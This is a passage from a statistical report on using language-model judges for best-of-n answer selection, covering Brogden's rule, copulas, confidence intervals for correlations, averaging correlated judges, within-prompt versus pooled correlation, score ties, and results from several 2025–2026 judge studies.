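With two outputs, the judges are equally good, and both do much worse than the normal model predicts. A validation study that tested them only on pairs would therefore find no difference between them. The difference appears as n grows, because the choice then depends increasingly on whether the judge can recognise the very best outputs, which the first judge cannot do at any n.

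The reason is that scores and quality don't have distributions of the same shape, which was Brogden's second condition. His first condition, the straight line, still holds because each judge uses only two scores and a line fits any two points. The expected gain is therefore still r times the expected highest score, in SDs above the mean. A good score is only a third of an SD above the mean for the judge that flags the worst tenth, because nine outputs in ten get it, and 3 SDs above the mean for the judge that flags the best tenth. Multiplying these scores by the r of 0.585 gives 0.195 and 1.755.

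Tied scores matter for real judges, but they don't explain the difference between these two. Adding a tiny random number to every score would remove all the ties, leave both correlations practically unchanged and produce the same gains. Real judges that lean one way or the other also seem quite plausible. For example, a language model may spot an off-topic or garbled answer without being able to tell a good answer from an excellent one.

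A developer who mainly worries about the occasional terrible answer might reasonably prefer the judge with the smaller gain, 0.19 SD. When that judge selects from ten outputs, it almost never returns one from the worst tenth. The other judge does so about 4% of the time, in the trials where it flags none of the outputs and picks at random.

### Smoother judges can differ too

Less artificial examples exist. In *Ordinal Optimisation and the Offline Multiple Noisy Secretary Problem*, Chin, Rowe and colleagues (2021) studied someone who takes noisy measurements of many candidates and keeps those that look best. The selection succeeds if at least one chosen candidate is truly in some top fraction of the population. They proved that, for a given number of candidates, the chance of success depends only on the copula, which fully describes how the percentiles of two quantities are related, whatever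 the shape of either distribution. Someone who keeps a single candidate needs to know, for instance, how often a candidate at the 99th percentile of the measurements is in the top tenth by true quality, and they can't work that out from one summary number.

Chin and colleagues show that under the copula of the joint normal distribution, the chance of success approaches 100% as the number of candidates grows. Under the Frank copula, another standard choice, it doesn't if the number of candidates kept stays fixed. A judge that follows a Frank copula and prefers the better of two outputs 59.7% of the time matches the normal judge at ρ = 0.3 on pairs. But by Chin and colleagues' formula, the chance that its top-scored output belongs to the best tenth never exceeds about 20%, even with unlimited outputs. The normal judge reaches 20% with ten outputs, 29% with 100 and about 57% with a million.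 If quality is normally distributed, the Frank judge's average gain levels off at about 0.49 SD, while the normal judge's is already 0.75 SD with 100 outputs.

Outputs in the top 0.01% of the normal judge's scores are noticeably better, on average, than those in the top 1%, while for the Frank judge the two groups are almost equally good. A validation study with a few hundred outputs contains only a handful with scores that high, so researchers can hardly tell from it which kind of judge they have. This is a reason to trust the left side of the gain table more than the right. Replacing a strong judge that picks from four outputs with a weak judge that picks from 100 works only if the weak judge's scores still separate better outputs from worse ones at the very top.

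### What a simulation can establish

This kind of simulation shows what follows from an assumed joint distribution. It can confirm a derivation and produce figures that few people would guess, such as the 32% of picks that are worse than average. It can also refute a general claim. The two crude judges, though invented, disprove the idea that r alone determines the gain.

The simulation can't show that any actual judge has the assumed distribution. Running the program for ten million trials instead of 100,000 would make the gains in the table more precise, but it would add no evidence about a language model that scores essays. The formula for S guarantees that the recovery will be ρ, so anyone who reports a simulation in which a judge at 0.3 achieves 30% of the possible gain has restated their assumption. The result shouldn't count as additional evidence beyond Brogden's proof.

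Meyer remarks that people often use the normal model mainly because it is easy to parameterise and work with, which has little to do with judges. He also mentions that the normal copula drew public attention for its role in valuing the structured financial products that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. The behaviour of the extremes mattered a great deal there too.

Landesberg uses the model more modestly, as a baseline. If a real judge's recovery is lower than its correlation among outputs to the same prompt, the real data depart from the model in some way, and one can look for the cause, such as tied scores or noise that varies with quality.

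*Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (Lu and Smits, 2026) considers an evaluator who accepts a fixed share of candidates on the basis of true value plus an error. If every error shrinks by the same proportion, neither the average true value of the accepted candidates nor the share of them above any given quality standard can fall, whatever the joint distribution of value and error. The same holds for best-of-n selection, which is equivalent to a mixture of such cutoffs, so reducing a judge's noise in this way can't lower the expected quality of the output it selects. The theorem doesn't rank two judges whose errors have different shapes, so it is consistent with the results for the crude judges above. To calculate the exact size of the gain, Lu and Smits also have to assume joint normality.

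### Simulating quality with fat tails

One way to test a simulation is to change its assumed distribution and check whether the result changes. Beale (2026), in *Quantifying how AI Panels improve precision*, did this while studying how much averaging the scores of several AI systems improves the screening of job applicants. He had five AI systems rate 200 outline CVs of company directors for a board position at each of five large British companies, and used a weighted average of the systems' scores as a stand-in for true quality. These averages were close to normally distributed but had a fat upper tail, meaning there were more outstanding candidates than a normal distribution would produce.

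Beale then generated artificial data for 2,000 candidates and 100 AI systems, with a similar fat tail. He measured precision, the share of candidates selected for a group, such as the top fifth, who truly belong in it. He fitted an exponent that describes how fast precision rises as more systems are added to the panel. The exponent was essentially the same when he removed the fat tail, so he concluded that the result doesn't depend on the details of the distribution.

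The check is weaker than it sounds. Beale printed the code with the tail switched off. In it, each artificial system's score mixes a shared component with private noise, much like S above. To produce the fat tail, a function then stretches high scores upward. Stretching doesn't change the order in which a system ranks the candidates, and precision depends only on order, so the fat tail could hardly have made a difference for a single system. It could matter for panels, where the program averages the stretched scores, but even there precision gives no extra weight to finding someone exceptional. The simulated truth is also the average of all 100 systems, which rules out any error that they share.

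A separate simulation in the same paper bears more directly on the normal model. Beale drew true quality from four distributions: the normal and three with fatter upper tails (a lognormal, a Pareto and a Student's t). He added normal noise, scaled to produce a chosen correlation, and measured the precision of a single judge. For the top 20% of candidates, all four distributions gave similar results. His approximation for that group is

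$$P(20\%) \approx 0.2 + 0.5\rho + 0.3\rho^{10}$$

which gives 35% at ρ = 0.3, compared with 20% for random selection. For smaller top groups the distributions diverged sharply. With normal quality, precision fell as the group became smaller. With very fat-tailed quality it rose, because a few candidates were so far ahead of the rest that ordinary noise couldn't hide them.

So the correlation is a fairly good guide to precision when a user keeps the top fifth, at least across these four distributions, but a poor one when the user keeps only the top few in a thousand. Beale warns against counting on the rise in precision even where quality has fat tails, because the rise depends on the noise being normal and additive. If the judge's errors also have fat tails, an extreme score may come from an extreme error, which becomes a serious problem when a reward model is used to select very strongly.

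## Two small language models that correlate about 0.3 with human ratings

The simulated judge's correlation of 0.3 was built into its formula. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, a study from September 2026, measured two real judges, Meta's LLaMA-3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, whose correlations were close to 0.3.

The judges scored answers from the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, which had been given extra training to follow instructions. The model answered 100 questions, 20 each on factual knowledge, instruction following, mathematics, reasoning and writing. It answered each question three times, at low, medium and high temperature (the setting that controls how random its word choices are). Nine people scored all 300 answers from 0 to 100, and their average served as the human score. Each judge scored every answer three times on a fixed rubric,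 and the average of the three served as the judge's score.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human scores | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| 95% interval | 0.145 to 0.405 | 0.178 to 0.491 |
| Average excess over the human score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |
| Average size of the error | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |

The two judges correlate at 0.531 with each other, more than either does with the human raters. Noise in the human scores can't explain this, since pairs of human raters correlate at 0.967 on average.

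The study concludes that a judge can be highly repeatable without being reliable by human standards, so developers need to measure both. The results support this, since LLaMA repeats its own scores more often than Qwen does, but its scores agree less with human ratings. Both models' correlations with human ratings are also below 0.40, the lowest correlation in the healthcare review by Li and colleagues. The study doesn't examine whether such judges could help someone choose among several answers.

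### What the correlations would mean for selection

If the normal model holds, picking the highest-rated of four answers would raise quality by about 0.28 SD with LLaMA as the judge and 0.35 SD with Qwen, compared with 1.03 SD for a perfect judge. Overrating all four answers by the same amount wouldn't reduce these gains. Neither would a bias that varies by subject, because all four answers are to the same question.

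A bias that varies among answers to the same question is harmful, and both judges show signs of one. LLaMA's average error was 32.0 points on low-temperature answers and 24.3 on high-temperature ones, while Qwen's was 22.1 and 14.7. Since both judges tend to score too high, they may overrate low-temperature answers especially, perhaps because these read more smoothly. Someone choosing among answers generated at different temperatures would then pick the low-temperature one too often.

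A bigger uncertainty is whether the correlations hold among answers to the same question, as the predicted gains of 0.28 and 0.35 SD assume. The study reports correlations over all 300 answers, by subject and by temperature, but none within questions. The temperature figures don't help, because each temperature group contains only one answer per question. A judge could reach 0.3 just by giving higher scores on questions GPT-2 can handle, even if it can't tell which of the three answers to a question is best. The correlation within questions could also be higher than the overall figure. The study's data would be enough to calculate it.

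### How precise a measured correlation is

The usual way to calculate a confidence interval for r is Fisher's transformation,

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

If the two sets of scores are jointly normal, z is approximately normal with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), where n is now the number of outputs in the validation sample. For r = 0.3 and 30 outputs, z is 0.310 and its standard error is 0.192. The range within 1.96 standard errors of z is -0.068 to 0.687, which converts back to correlations of -0.07 to 0.60.

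| Outputs rated | 95% interval for r = 0.3 | Predicted best-of-4 gain |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | -0.07 to 0.60 | -0.07 to 0.61 SD |
| 100 | 0.11 to 0.47 | 0.11 to 0.48 SD |
| 200 | 0.17 to 0.42 | 0.17 to 0.43 SD |
| 1,000 | 0.24 to 0.36 | 0.25 to 0.37 SD |

With 30 outputs, a developer can't tell whether the judge's true correlation with human ratings is zero or twice the measured value. Even with 200 outputs, the predicted gain is uncertain by a factor of about 2.5.

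The two-judge study calculated its intervals by bootstrapping instead. It drew 300 answers at random, with replacement, from the original 300, recalculated the correlation, and did this 5,000 times. Its intervals are wider than Fisher's, which for Qwen would be 0.24 to 0.44, but they may still be too narrow because the procedure treats three answers to one question as unrelated. Resampling whole questions would have been safer.

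The data don't establish that Qwen is the better judge overall. A standard test for two correlations measured on the same outputs gives a p-value of about 0.2 for the difference. The difference is much larger on the 60 mathematics answers, where Qwen's correlation is 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.67, by Fisher's method) and LLaMA's is 0.03 (-0.23 to 0.28). On reasoning and writing, neither judge's correlation is clearly different from zero.

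### Choosing which outputs people should rate

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses other language models to choose which outputs people rate, since human ratings are expensive. Suppose a developer has 300 outputs and can afford 30 ratings. The judge and several other models score all 300, and a program calculates how well the judge agrees with the other models on average. The program then draws 20 random subsets of 30 outputs, repeats the calculation on each, and keeps the subset whose result is closest to the result for all 300. People rate only those 30, and the judge's agreement with their ratings serves as the estimate of its agreement with people on all 300.

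The method is based on the assumption that a subset that misrepresents the judge's agreement with other models also tends to misrepresent its agreement with people. Unell and colleagues tested it on 15 sets of human ratings, with each of five models as the judge and with 5 to 50 ratings. It reduced the average estimation error by 18.7% compared with random subsets and needed 32.5% fewer ratings for the same accuracy.

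The method's average error was lower than random selection's in 83.8% of the comparisons. But a developer validating a judge runs only one trial, and in a single trial the method beat random selection only 53.8% of the time. The advantage was largest with five ratings and, measured trial by trial, had mostly disappeared by 50. The tests covered Spearman's and Kendall's correlations and two other agreement measures, but not Pearson's r. If the saving carried over to Pearson's r, 30 chosen outputs would be about as informative as 44 random ones, and an interval for r = 0.3 based on 44 outputs still runs from about 0 to 0.55.

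### Averaging several judges

A developer with two weak judges might hope to get a good one by averaging their scores. Put human and judge scores on a scale with mean 0 and SD 1. Suppose that each of k judges has correlation r with the human scores and correlation c with every other judge. The average of the judges' scores then has covariance r with the human scores, the same as each judge alone. Its variance is smaller than 1. The sum of the k scores has a variance of k + k(k − 1)c, and dividing by k² gives (1 + (k − 1)c)/k. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two SDs, so the average has correlation

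$$r_k = r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}}$$

As k grows, this approaches r/√c. For r = 0.3:

| Judges averaged | c = 0.09 | c = 0.25 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

At c = 0.09, which is r², the judges' scores correlate only because they all track quality, so their errors are independent and averaging removes them completely. At c = 0.5, the judges share many errors, which averaging can't remove.

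LLaMA and Qwen are close to the last column. For unequal judges, the same derivation gives their average a correlation with human ratings of (0.275 + 0.340)/√(2 × 1.531), or 0.35. This is barely above Qwen's 0.34 alone, and the best possible weighting of the two reaches only 0.36. If their errors were independent, the average would reach 0.42.

A mutual correlation of around 0.5 doesn't seem unusual. In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) found correlations of 0.45 to 0.53 between indicators of error in panels drawn from 13 open-weight judges. Averaging repeated scores from one model helps even less, because c is then close to 1. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), a GPT-5 judge matched the group's average rating about as well as two randomly chosen people did, and averaging several runs of it helped only modestly.

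Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, measured the effect of averaging directly. Five language models and three people rated 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. For hallucinations (made-up content), one judge correlated at about 0.29 with the average of two people, and the average of five judges correlated at 0.41. The judges correlated with each other at 0.35, and from that the formula predicts 0.42 for the five-judge average.

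A third person's ratings correlated at about 0.44 with the same two-person average, and Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no number of such judges would reach that level. They extrapolate by assuming that each added judge improves the correlation about 0.6 times as much as the one before. The improvements shrink more slowly in the formula, so eight judges like these would match the third person. The paper's conclusion looks safer for ratings of linguistic acceptability, where the formula's limit is about 0.42 and the third person's correlation is 0.43.

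Beale's panels of AI systems for screening CVs seem to improve much faster. He measured precision on a scale where 0 is random selection and 1 is perfect. For one company, it rose from 0.59 with one system to 0.73 with two, 0.80 with three and 0.85 with four. This slightly exceeded the prediction of the Spearman-Brown formula, a result from psychological testing,

$$R_k = \frac{kc}{1+(k-1)c}$$

which follows from the averaging formula if errors are independent, since c then equals r² and R<sub>k</sub> is the square of r<sub>k</sub>. It approaches 1 as the panel grows.

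But Beale measured precision against the systems' own weighted average, so any error they all made counted as correct. Five systems that correlate with each other at 0.545, as these do, would each correlate at about 0.80 with their simple average even if none of them could judge a CV. Beale reports an average correlation of 0.79 with his weighted average. His results show how quickly a panel approaches its own consensus, and he warns that the figures are an upper bound for this reason.

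Panels that vote on verdicts have the same problem. The expression under the square root in the averaging formula, with c now the correlation between judges' errors, gives the number of independent judges that a panel is worth. In Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine language models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and the majority label among 100 people served as the right answer. The nine were worth 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model, and on two related datasets the best single model beat the panel. (Finding the best model takes human labels, of course, so a panel can still be a sensible choice for someone who has none.)

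Small models from the LLaMA and Qwen families did somewhat better in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026). Five small models, each with two prompts, made ten judges that were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Three much stronger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were equivalent to only 1.4, although each was right 91 to 93% of the time on the same kind of task. Using judges from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors. Pooling may help weak judges more than strong ones. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), combining three weak judges of debate speeches improved results by 5 points, while combining strong ones had no effect.

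### Agreement between judges

Developers without human ratings sometimes treat agreement among judges as evidence that the scores are valid, which assumes that the judges' errors are independent. If LLaMA and Qwen shared only their link to quality, the correlation between their scores would be the product of their correlations with quality. Their correlation of 0.531 would then imply that each correlates with quality at about 0.73. Their actual correlations with human ratings are 0.275 and 0.340, whose product is 0.09, so most of their agreement comes from something the human raters didn't reward.

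Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar pattern with larger models. On linguistic acceptability, judges correlated with each other at 0.356 and people with each other at 0.357, but judges correlated with people at only 0.207. Similar agreement within each group therefore did not show that the judges could replace the people. The gap was smaller on task quality, a more objective criterion, where judges correlated with people at 0.418 and people with each other at 0.474.

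Even when all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, as they did on 319 of 1,000 items, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%.

Disagreement between two judges is more informative than agreement, because it limits how good they can both be. Two judges that each correlate at 0.8 with quality must correlate at 0.28 or more with each other, so if they correlate at only 0.1, at least one of them must correlate with quality at less than 0.8.

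## Choosing the best of four chatbot answers

The study of LLaMA and Qwen left out the correlation among answers to the same question, the most important figure for selection. Landesberg measured it in a much larger test and also recorded how good the judge's choices were.

The test uses 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put questions to anonymous chatbots. Each prompt has four answers from Meta's Llama models. Two come from a model with 70 billion parameters, a third from the same model with a different system prompt, and the fourth from a model with 405 billion parameters. GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, and the highest-scoring answer counted as its choice. Ties were broken at random. Landesberg measured each answer's quality with a stored reference label, a number from 0 to 1 that is only a proxy for human judgement.

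| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled correlation | 0.47 | not given |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 | 0.23 to 0.30 |
| Recovery | 21.0% | 18.9% to 23.3% |
| Top-1 accuracy | 31.6% | 30.9% to 32.3% |

The pooled correlation covers all the answers to all the prompts at once. Top-1 accuracy is how often the judge picked the answer with the best label. Random choice would do this 25% of the time.

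With the labels on a 100-point scale, a random answer averages an estimated 76 points, the judge's choice 78 and the best of the four 85, based on other figures in the study. Using the judge gained about 2 points over a random answer, out of a possible 9.

Under the normal model, a judge with a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 would recover 27% of the possible gain and have a top-1 accuracy of about 35%. GPT-5 did somewhat worse on both, and Landesberg thinks tied scores explain much of the shortfall. But most of the gap between 0.47 and 21% comes from the difference between the two correlations, 0.47 and 0.27.

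### Prompt averages and differences between answers

Every score can be split into the average for its prompt and the answer's deviation from that average. If S is the judge's score and O the reference label for answer i to prompt x, then

$$S_{x,i} = \bar{S}_x + s_{x,i}, \qquad O_{x,i} = \bar{O}_x + o_{x,i}$$

The within-prompt correlation is the correlation between the deviations s and o. Only these deviations affect the choice among answers to one prompt, because the prompt average is the same for every answer.

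The pooled correlation depends on both parts. Let B be the share of the variance that lies between prompt averages and W the share that lies within prompts, with subscripts for the judge's scores and the labels. Then

$$r_{\text{pooled}} = r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{B_S B_O} + r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{W_S W_O}$$

where r<sub>between</sub> is the correlation between the two sets of prompt averages.

In Landesberg's data, 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels lies between prompts, because some prompts get worse answers from every model. The first square root, which covers variance between prompts, is therefore 0.77, and the second, which covers variance within prompts, is 0.22. Agreement about which answer to the same prompt is better contributes 0.27 × 0.22, or 0.06, to the pooled correlation of 0.47. The other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts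 have good answers.

Choosing the judge with the higher pooled correlation can mean choosing one that is useless for picking the best answer. With the same shares of variance, a judge that predicted every prompt average perfectly but couldn't distinguish between answers to the same prompt would have a pooled correlation of 0.77 and a recovery of zero. If another judge ranked the answers to each prompt perfectly but its prompt averages were unrelated to the true ones, its pooled correlation would be only 0.22, although its recovery would be 100%.

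A small example shows the same thing with actual scores.

| Prompt | Answer | Reference score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 9 | 8 |
| Easy | B | 8 | 9 |
| Easy | C | 8 | 7 |
| Easy | D | 7 | 8 |
| Hard | A | 2 | 3 |
| Hard | B | 3 | 2 |
| Hard | C | 4 | 3 |
| Hard | D | 3 | 4 |

Both sets of scores average 8 on the easy prompt and 3 on the hard one, and the pooled correlation is 0.93. But the judge chooses B on the easy prompt and D on the hard one. These have reference scores of 8 and 3, the same as a random choice would average. The within-prompt correlation and the recovery are both 0.

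A judge's pooled correlation can rise even when its choices stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes a way to calibrate judges by using a small set of reference labels to convert their scores into predicted labels. Landesberg applied it to five judges. In its basic form, where a higher judge score never leads to a lower prediction, calibration raised their pooled correlations by 23% on average and lowered their recovery by 0.3 percentage points. Maven's *Calibrate LLM-as-a-judge for Real-world Impact* advertises a session on calibration taught by Landesberg, so he had no obvious motive to understate its value.

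A more flexible version of the method also accounts for each answer's length, which can change how the answers are ranked. It raised recovery by 2.6 points but made the judges slightly less accurate on pairs of answers with different scores, probably because length broke many ties, often in the wrong direction.

### Adding obviously bad answers

The data also contain a fifth answer to each prompt, from a model instructed to be unhelpful. Including these answers raises the pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%. When an ordinary answer and a deliberately bad one have different scores, the judge prefers the ordinary one 98.2% of the time. Including the fifth answer does not make the judge any better at choosing among the other four.

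Recovery, like the correlation, depends on the answers the judge has to choose from. A wider range of quality makes the same judge look better, which is range restriction in reverse. Suppose each prompt in the small example had a fifth answer that both the judge and the reference scored at 0. The within-prompt correlation would rise from 0 to 0.94, and recovery from 0 to 52%, because a random choice would land on the fifth answer one time in five and the judge would always avoid it.

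The 67.2% figure is still correct. If a developer's model produces a terrible answer one time in five, avoiding it is a large gain. The figure is misleading only if the developer's candidates are all competent and some in the validation set are not.

### Ties and pairwise judging

GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores in the main test. It gave identical scores to 66.5% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt, though only 16.1% of the pairs had identical reference labels. In a subsample of 500 prompts, at least two answers tied for the top score 99% of the time, so the judge mostly ruled out lower-scoring answers, and the final choice among the tied answers was random.

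The judge produced so many ties because it tended to give all the answers to one prompt the same few scores. Having only 20 score levels wouldn't be a serious problem if the judge spread its scores over them. In a simulation with a fixed amount of noise, Landesberg found that cutting a continuous scale to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, while cutting the scale to five levels lowered recovery to 40.8%. Averaging five repeated scorings of each answer reduced top-score ties from 99% of prompts to 29%, but accuracy on those prompts rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

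Another remedy is to show the judge two answers and ask which is better. Landesberg tried this on 7,000 pairs:

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tied pairs | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct choices, counting ties as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Best-of-2 recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores were equal although the labels were not. Direct comparison nearly always produced a preference on these, and it was right 78.5% of the time. The judge could apparently detect many differences that its scores didn't show. (The 7,000 pairs include 500 with a deliberately bad answer, which makes both methods look better than they would on ordinary pairs.)

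The improvement didn't carry over to a stricter test, in which the judge compared every pair among four answers. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26.2% with separate scores and 12.3% with comparisons over 100 prompts, and GPT-5 recovered 79.8% and 68.6% over 40 prompts. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. These samples are too small to show that comparisons are worse, but they give no evidence that comparisons are worth the extra cost.

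An earlier best-of-4 analysis had looked more promising. Recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3% when the judge's available comparisons replaced its separate scores, but only about one prompt in 5,000 had all six comparisons.

Ties also matter when the candidates are long reports. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested judges on the work of research agents, AI systems that search for evidence and write it up. They took a record of an agent's work or its final report and inserted one flaw, such as a citation that doesn't support its claim. A judge passed only if it scored the original higher than the flawed copy, so a tie counted as a failure. The best judges passed on 45.7% of reasoning flaws, 54.5% of tool-use flaws and 47.5% of flaws in the final report.

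Ties count as failures, which helps explain why these results are below the 50% expected from a coin toss. One model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.0% on reasoning flaws, almost certainly because it gave nearly every pair equal scores. Breaking those ties at random would have produced about 50%. The judges did much better when they scored individual steps or passages. GPT-5.4's accuracy on reasoning flaws rose from 37.1% to 55.7%, probably because one bad step has little effect on the score of a long piece of work.

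Wang and colleagues also ran a best-of-n test, in which the judge had to score the original above all of its four to seven flawed copies. Accuracy was lower than on single pairs, and they conclude that judge scores are less reliable for best-of-n selection. Some of that drop is inevitable, because a random guess is right half the time with two candidates and only 12.5% to 20% of the time with five to eight. The test also doesn't measure recovery, so picking a copy with one awkward sentence counts the same as picking one with invented evidence.

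### Doubts about the reference labels

Landesberg's two results for GPT-5 are hard to reconcile. When it scored answers separately, GPT-5 recovered 21.0% of the possible gain over 5,000 prompts and 79.8% over 40. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the interval for the large test suggests that a sample of 40 prompts should be accurate to within roughly 25 percentage points. The two tests probably used labels or judge scores from different sources.

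*Causal Judge Evaluation*, by Landesberg and Narayan, started from 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with the same five kinds of answer, but it used GPT-5 to supply the reference labels and a much cheaper model, GPT-4.1-nano, as the judge. If Landesberg reused those labels, as seems likely, they are AI scores and not human ratings, and the 21.0% recovery would measure agreement with GPT-5's scores. It would also be odd for GPT-5's new scores to correlate at only 0.47 with its earlier ones.

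The judge's separate scores in the main test may also have come from GPT-4.1-nano, although Landesberg names GPT-5. In another of his tests, with labels from the newer GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1-nano had a pooled correlation of 0.49 and a within-prompt correlation of 0.29, almost the same as in the main test. The match is incomplete, however, because its recovery was only 2%. If the separate scores did come from GPT-4.1-nano, the jump from 21.1% to 61.2% with direct comparison came at least partly from using a stronger judge, which would help explain why the jump disappeared in the stricter test.

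The formula for the pooled correlation holds no matter who supplied the scores. But we can't tell from the study how much human raters would have preferred the judge's choices.

### Five judges and Brogden's rule

Landesberg also tested five judges on the same sample of 500 prompts. The table compares each judge's measured recovery with the recovery predicted by Brogden's rule, which equals the judge's within-prompt correlation. Landesberg applies the rule to his main test, but the comparison across the five judges is this report's own.

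| Judge | Pooled r | Within-prompt r | Predicted recovery | Measured recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 47% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 42% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 27% | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 23% | 19% |

The predictions are off by 3.5 percentage points on average and 6 at most. With 500 prompts, errors of that size could easily be chance. Predictions based on the pooled correlation would have been too high for every judge, by 15 points on average. The rule works surprisingly well here given the number of ties. Ties made up 55% to 61% of pairs for every judge except GPT-5.2, which had 25%.

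The ranking of the judges is less reliable. If GPT-5 produced the labels, GPT-5.2 may lead partly because the two models are closely related.

The rule did less well on some other data. It fit the results on 512 maths problems, where the within-prompt correlation was 0.30 and recovery was 32%. But on 300 prompts from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, the correlation was 0.63 and recovery was 87%. On 300 pairs of answers from another dataset, HelpSteer2, the correlation was almost the same but recovery was only 50%. The shape of the distributions may explain these differences, as it did for the two crude judges in the simulation. For example, when one answer stands out from the rest, a judge can make many mistakes about the others without lowering recovery.

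Landesberg's title says that best-of-n decisions fail, and he describes the judge in the main test as capturing "just 21.0%" of the possible gain. Brogden would probably have called the same judge useful, since its choices are reliably better than random ones and the share of the gain it captures is close to what its within-prompt correlation predicts. Both descriptions are fair, but the first compares the judge with perfect selection and the second with random choice. Developers can't select perfectly, so the comparison with random choice is usually closer to their actual decision, although random choice isn't always the right baseline either.

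A pooled correlation of 0.47 does not imply a recovery of about 47%. Landesberg is clearly right about this, and his advice to report within-prompt correlation, ties, recovery and top-1 accuracy is sensible.

### The threshold of 0.4

Landesberg suggests that best-of-4 selection becomes practically meaningful at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4. The number comes from a curve on which 25% recovery requires a correlation of 0.17, 50% requires 0.42 and 75% requires 0.76. The low end of the curve doesn't match his main result, which was only 21% recovery at a correlation of 0.27. The middle fits better, since Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 48% at 0.42.

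A judge with a correlation of 0.4 recovers roughly half of the possible gain, but the gain doesn't jump there, or at 0.30 or 0.80. With a threshold of 0.4, a judge at 0.4 that gains 0.41 SD by choosing from four answers would pass, while one at 0.3 that gains 0.46 SD by choosing from ten would fail. It would be better to compare the expected gain, in points that mean something to users, with the cost of the extra answers and scores.

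A developer with a weak judge can also send some prompts to a better one, but needs a way to tell which prompts to send. The gap between the judge's top two scores didn't help, because it was nearly always zero. Landesberg got better results by asking the judge for a 95% confidence interval with each score. Using the reference labels for the quarter of prompts with the widest intervals achieved 26% of the gain that an ideal choice of prompts would have had over a random choice. The intervals were too narrow, containing the reference label only 74% of the time, but their relative widths were still useful for choosing prompts.

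The most worrying result for best-of-n selection comes from a pilot with 24 prompts. Developers usually sample several answers from one model, but the main test used answers from different models and instructions. In the pilot, Landesberg sampled four answers per prompt from Llama 3.3 70B, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2 for the labels. The pooled correlation was 0.70 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.29, but recovery was only 2.2% and top-1 accuracy was 27.4%.

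The judge looked almost worthless in the pilot, but the pilot had only 24 prompts. If recovery varies from prompt to prompt about as much as in the main test, the margin of error is roughly 30 percentage points either way, which is too wide to distinguish a recovery of zero from the 29% that Brogden's rule predicts. Landesberg calls the result preliminary, though he repeats it in his conclusion.

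Range restriction is still a good reason to expect lower correlations here, since answers from one model tend to be similar. GPT-4.1-mini had a within-prompt correlation of 0.47 when the answers came from different sources, but with so few prompts, the difference between the two settings could be due to chance. Repeating the pilot with 1,000 prompts would be cheap and probably more useful to developers than the main test.

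### Judges that did worse than no selection

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) have already run a larger study of answers from one model at a time, *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*. They tested ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters on maths, programming and instruction-following tasks. For each question, a model produced ten answers and the judge picked one. Nine answers involved some randomness, and the tenth was the greedy answer, produced by taking the most probable next word at every step.

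The greedy answer is often better than a random one, and a developer can have it without generating the other nine or running a judge. Zhou and colleagues therefore used it as their baseline:

$$h = \frac{p_{\text{judge}} - p_{\text{greedy}}}{p_{\text{best}} - p_{\text{greedy}}}$$

Here p is average performance on the task, and p<sub>best</sub> is performance when always choosing the best of the ten answers. A judge with a negative h does worse than no selection. The table also gives an approximate recovery, converted from the average h by treating random choice as zero.

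| Judge | h | Approximate recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 | 31% |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 31% |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | 0.095 | 24% |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 | 19% |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 | 19% |
| SFR-Judge 12B | 0.013 | 17% |
| Greedy answer, no judge | 0 | 16% |
| OffsetBias 8B | -0.020 | 15% |
| Prometheus-2 8x7B | -0.079 | 10% |
| Prometheus-2 7B | -0.107 | 7% |
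| Themis 8B | -0.149 | 4% |
| Random choice | -0.193 | 0% |

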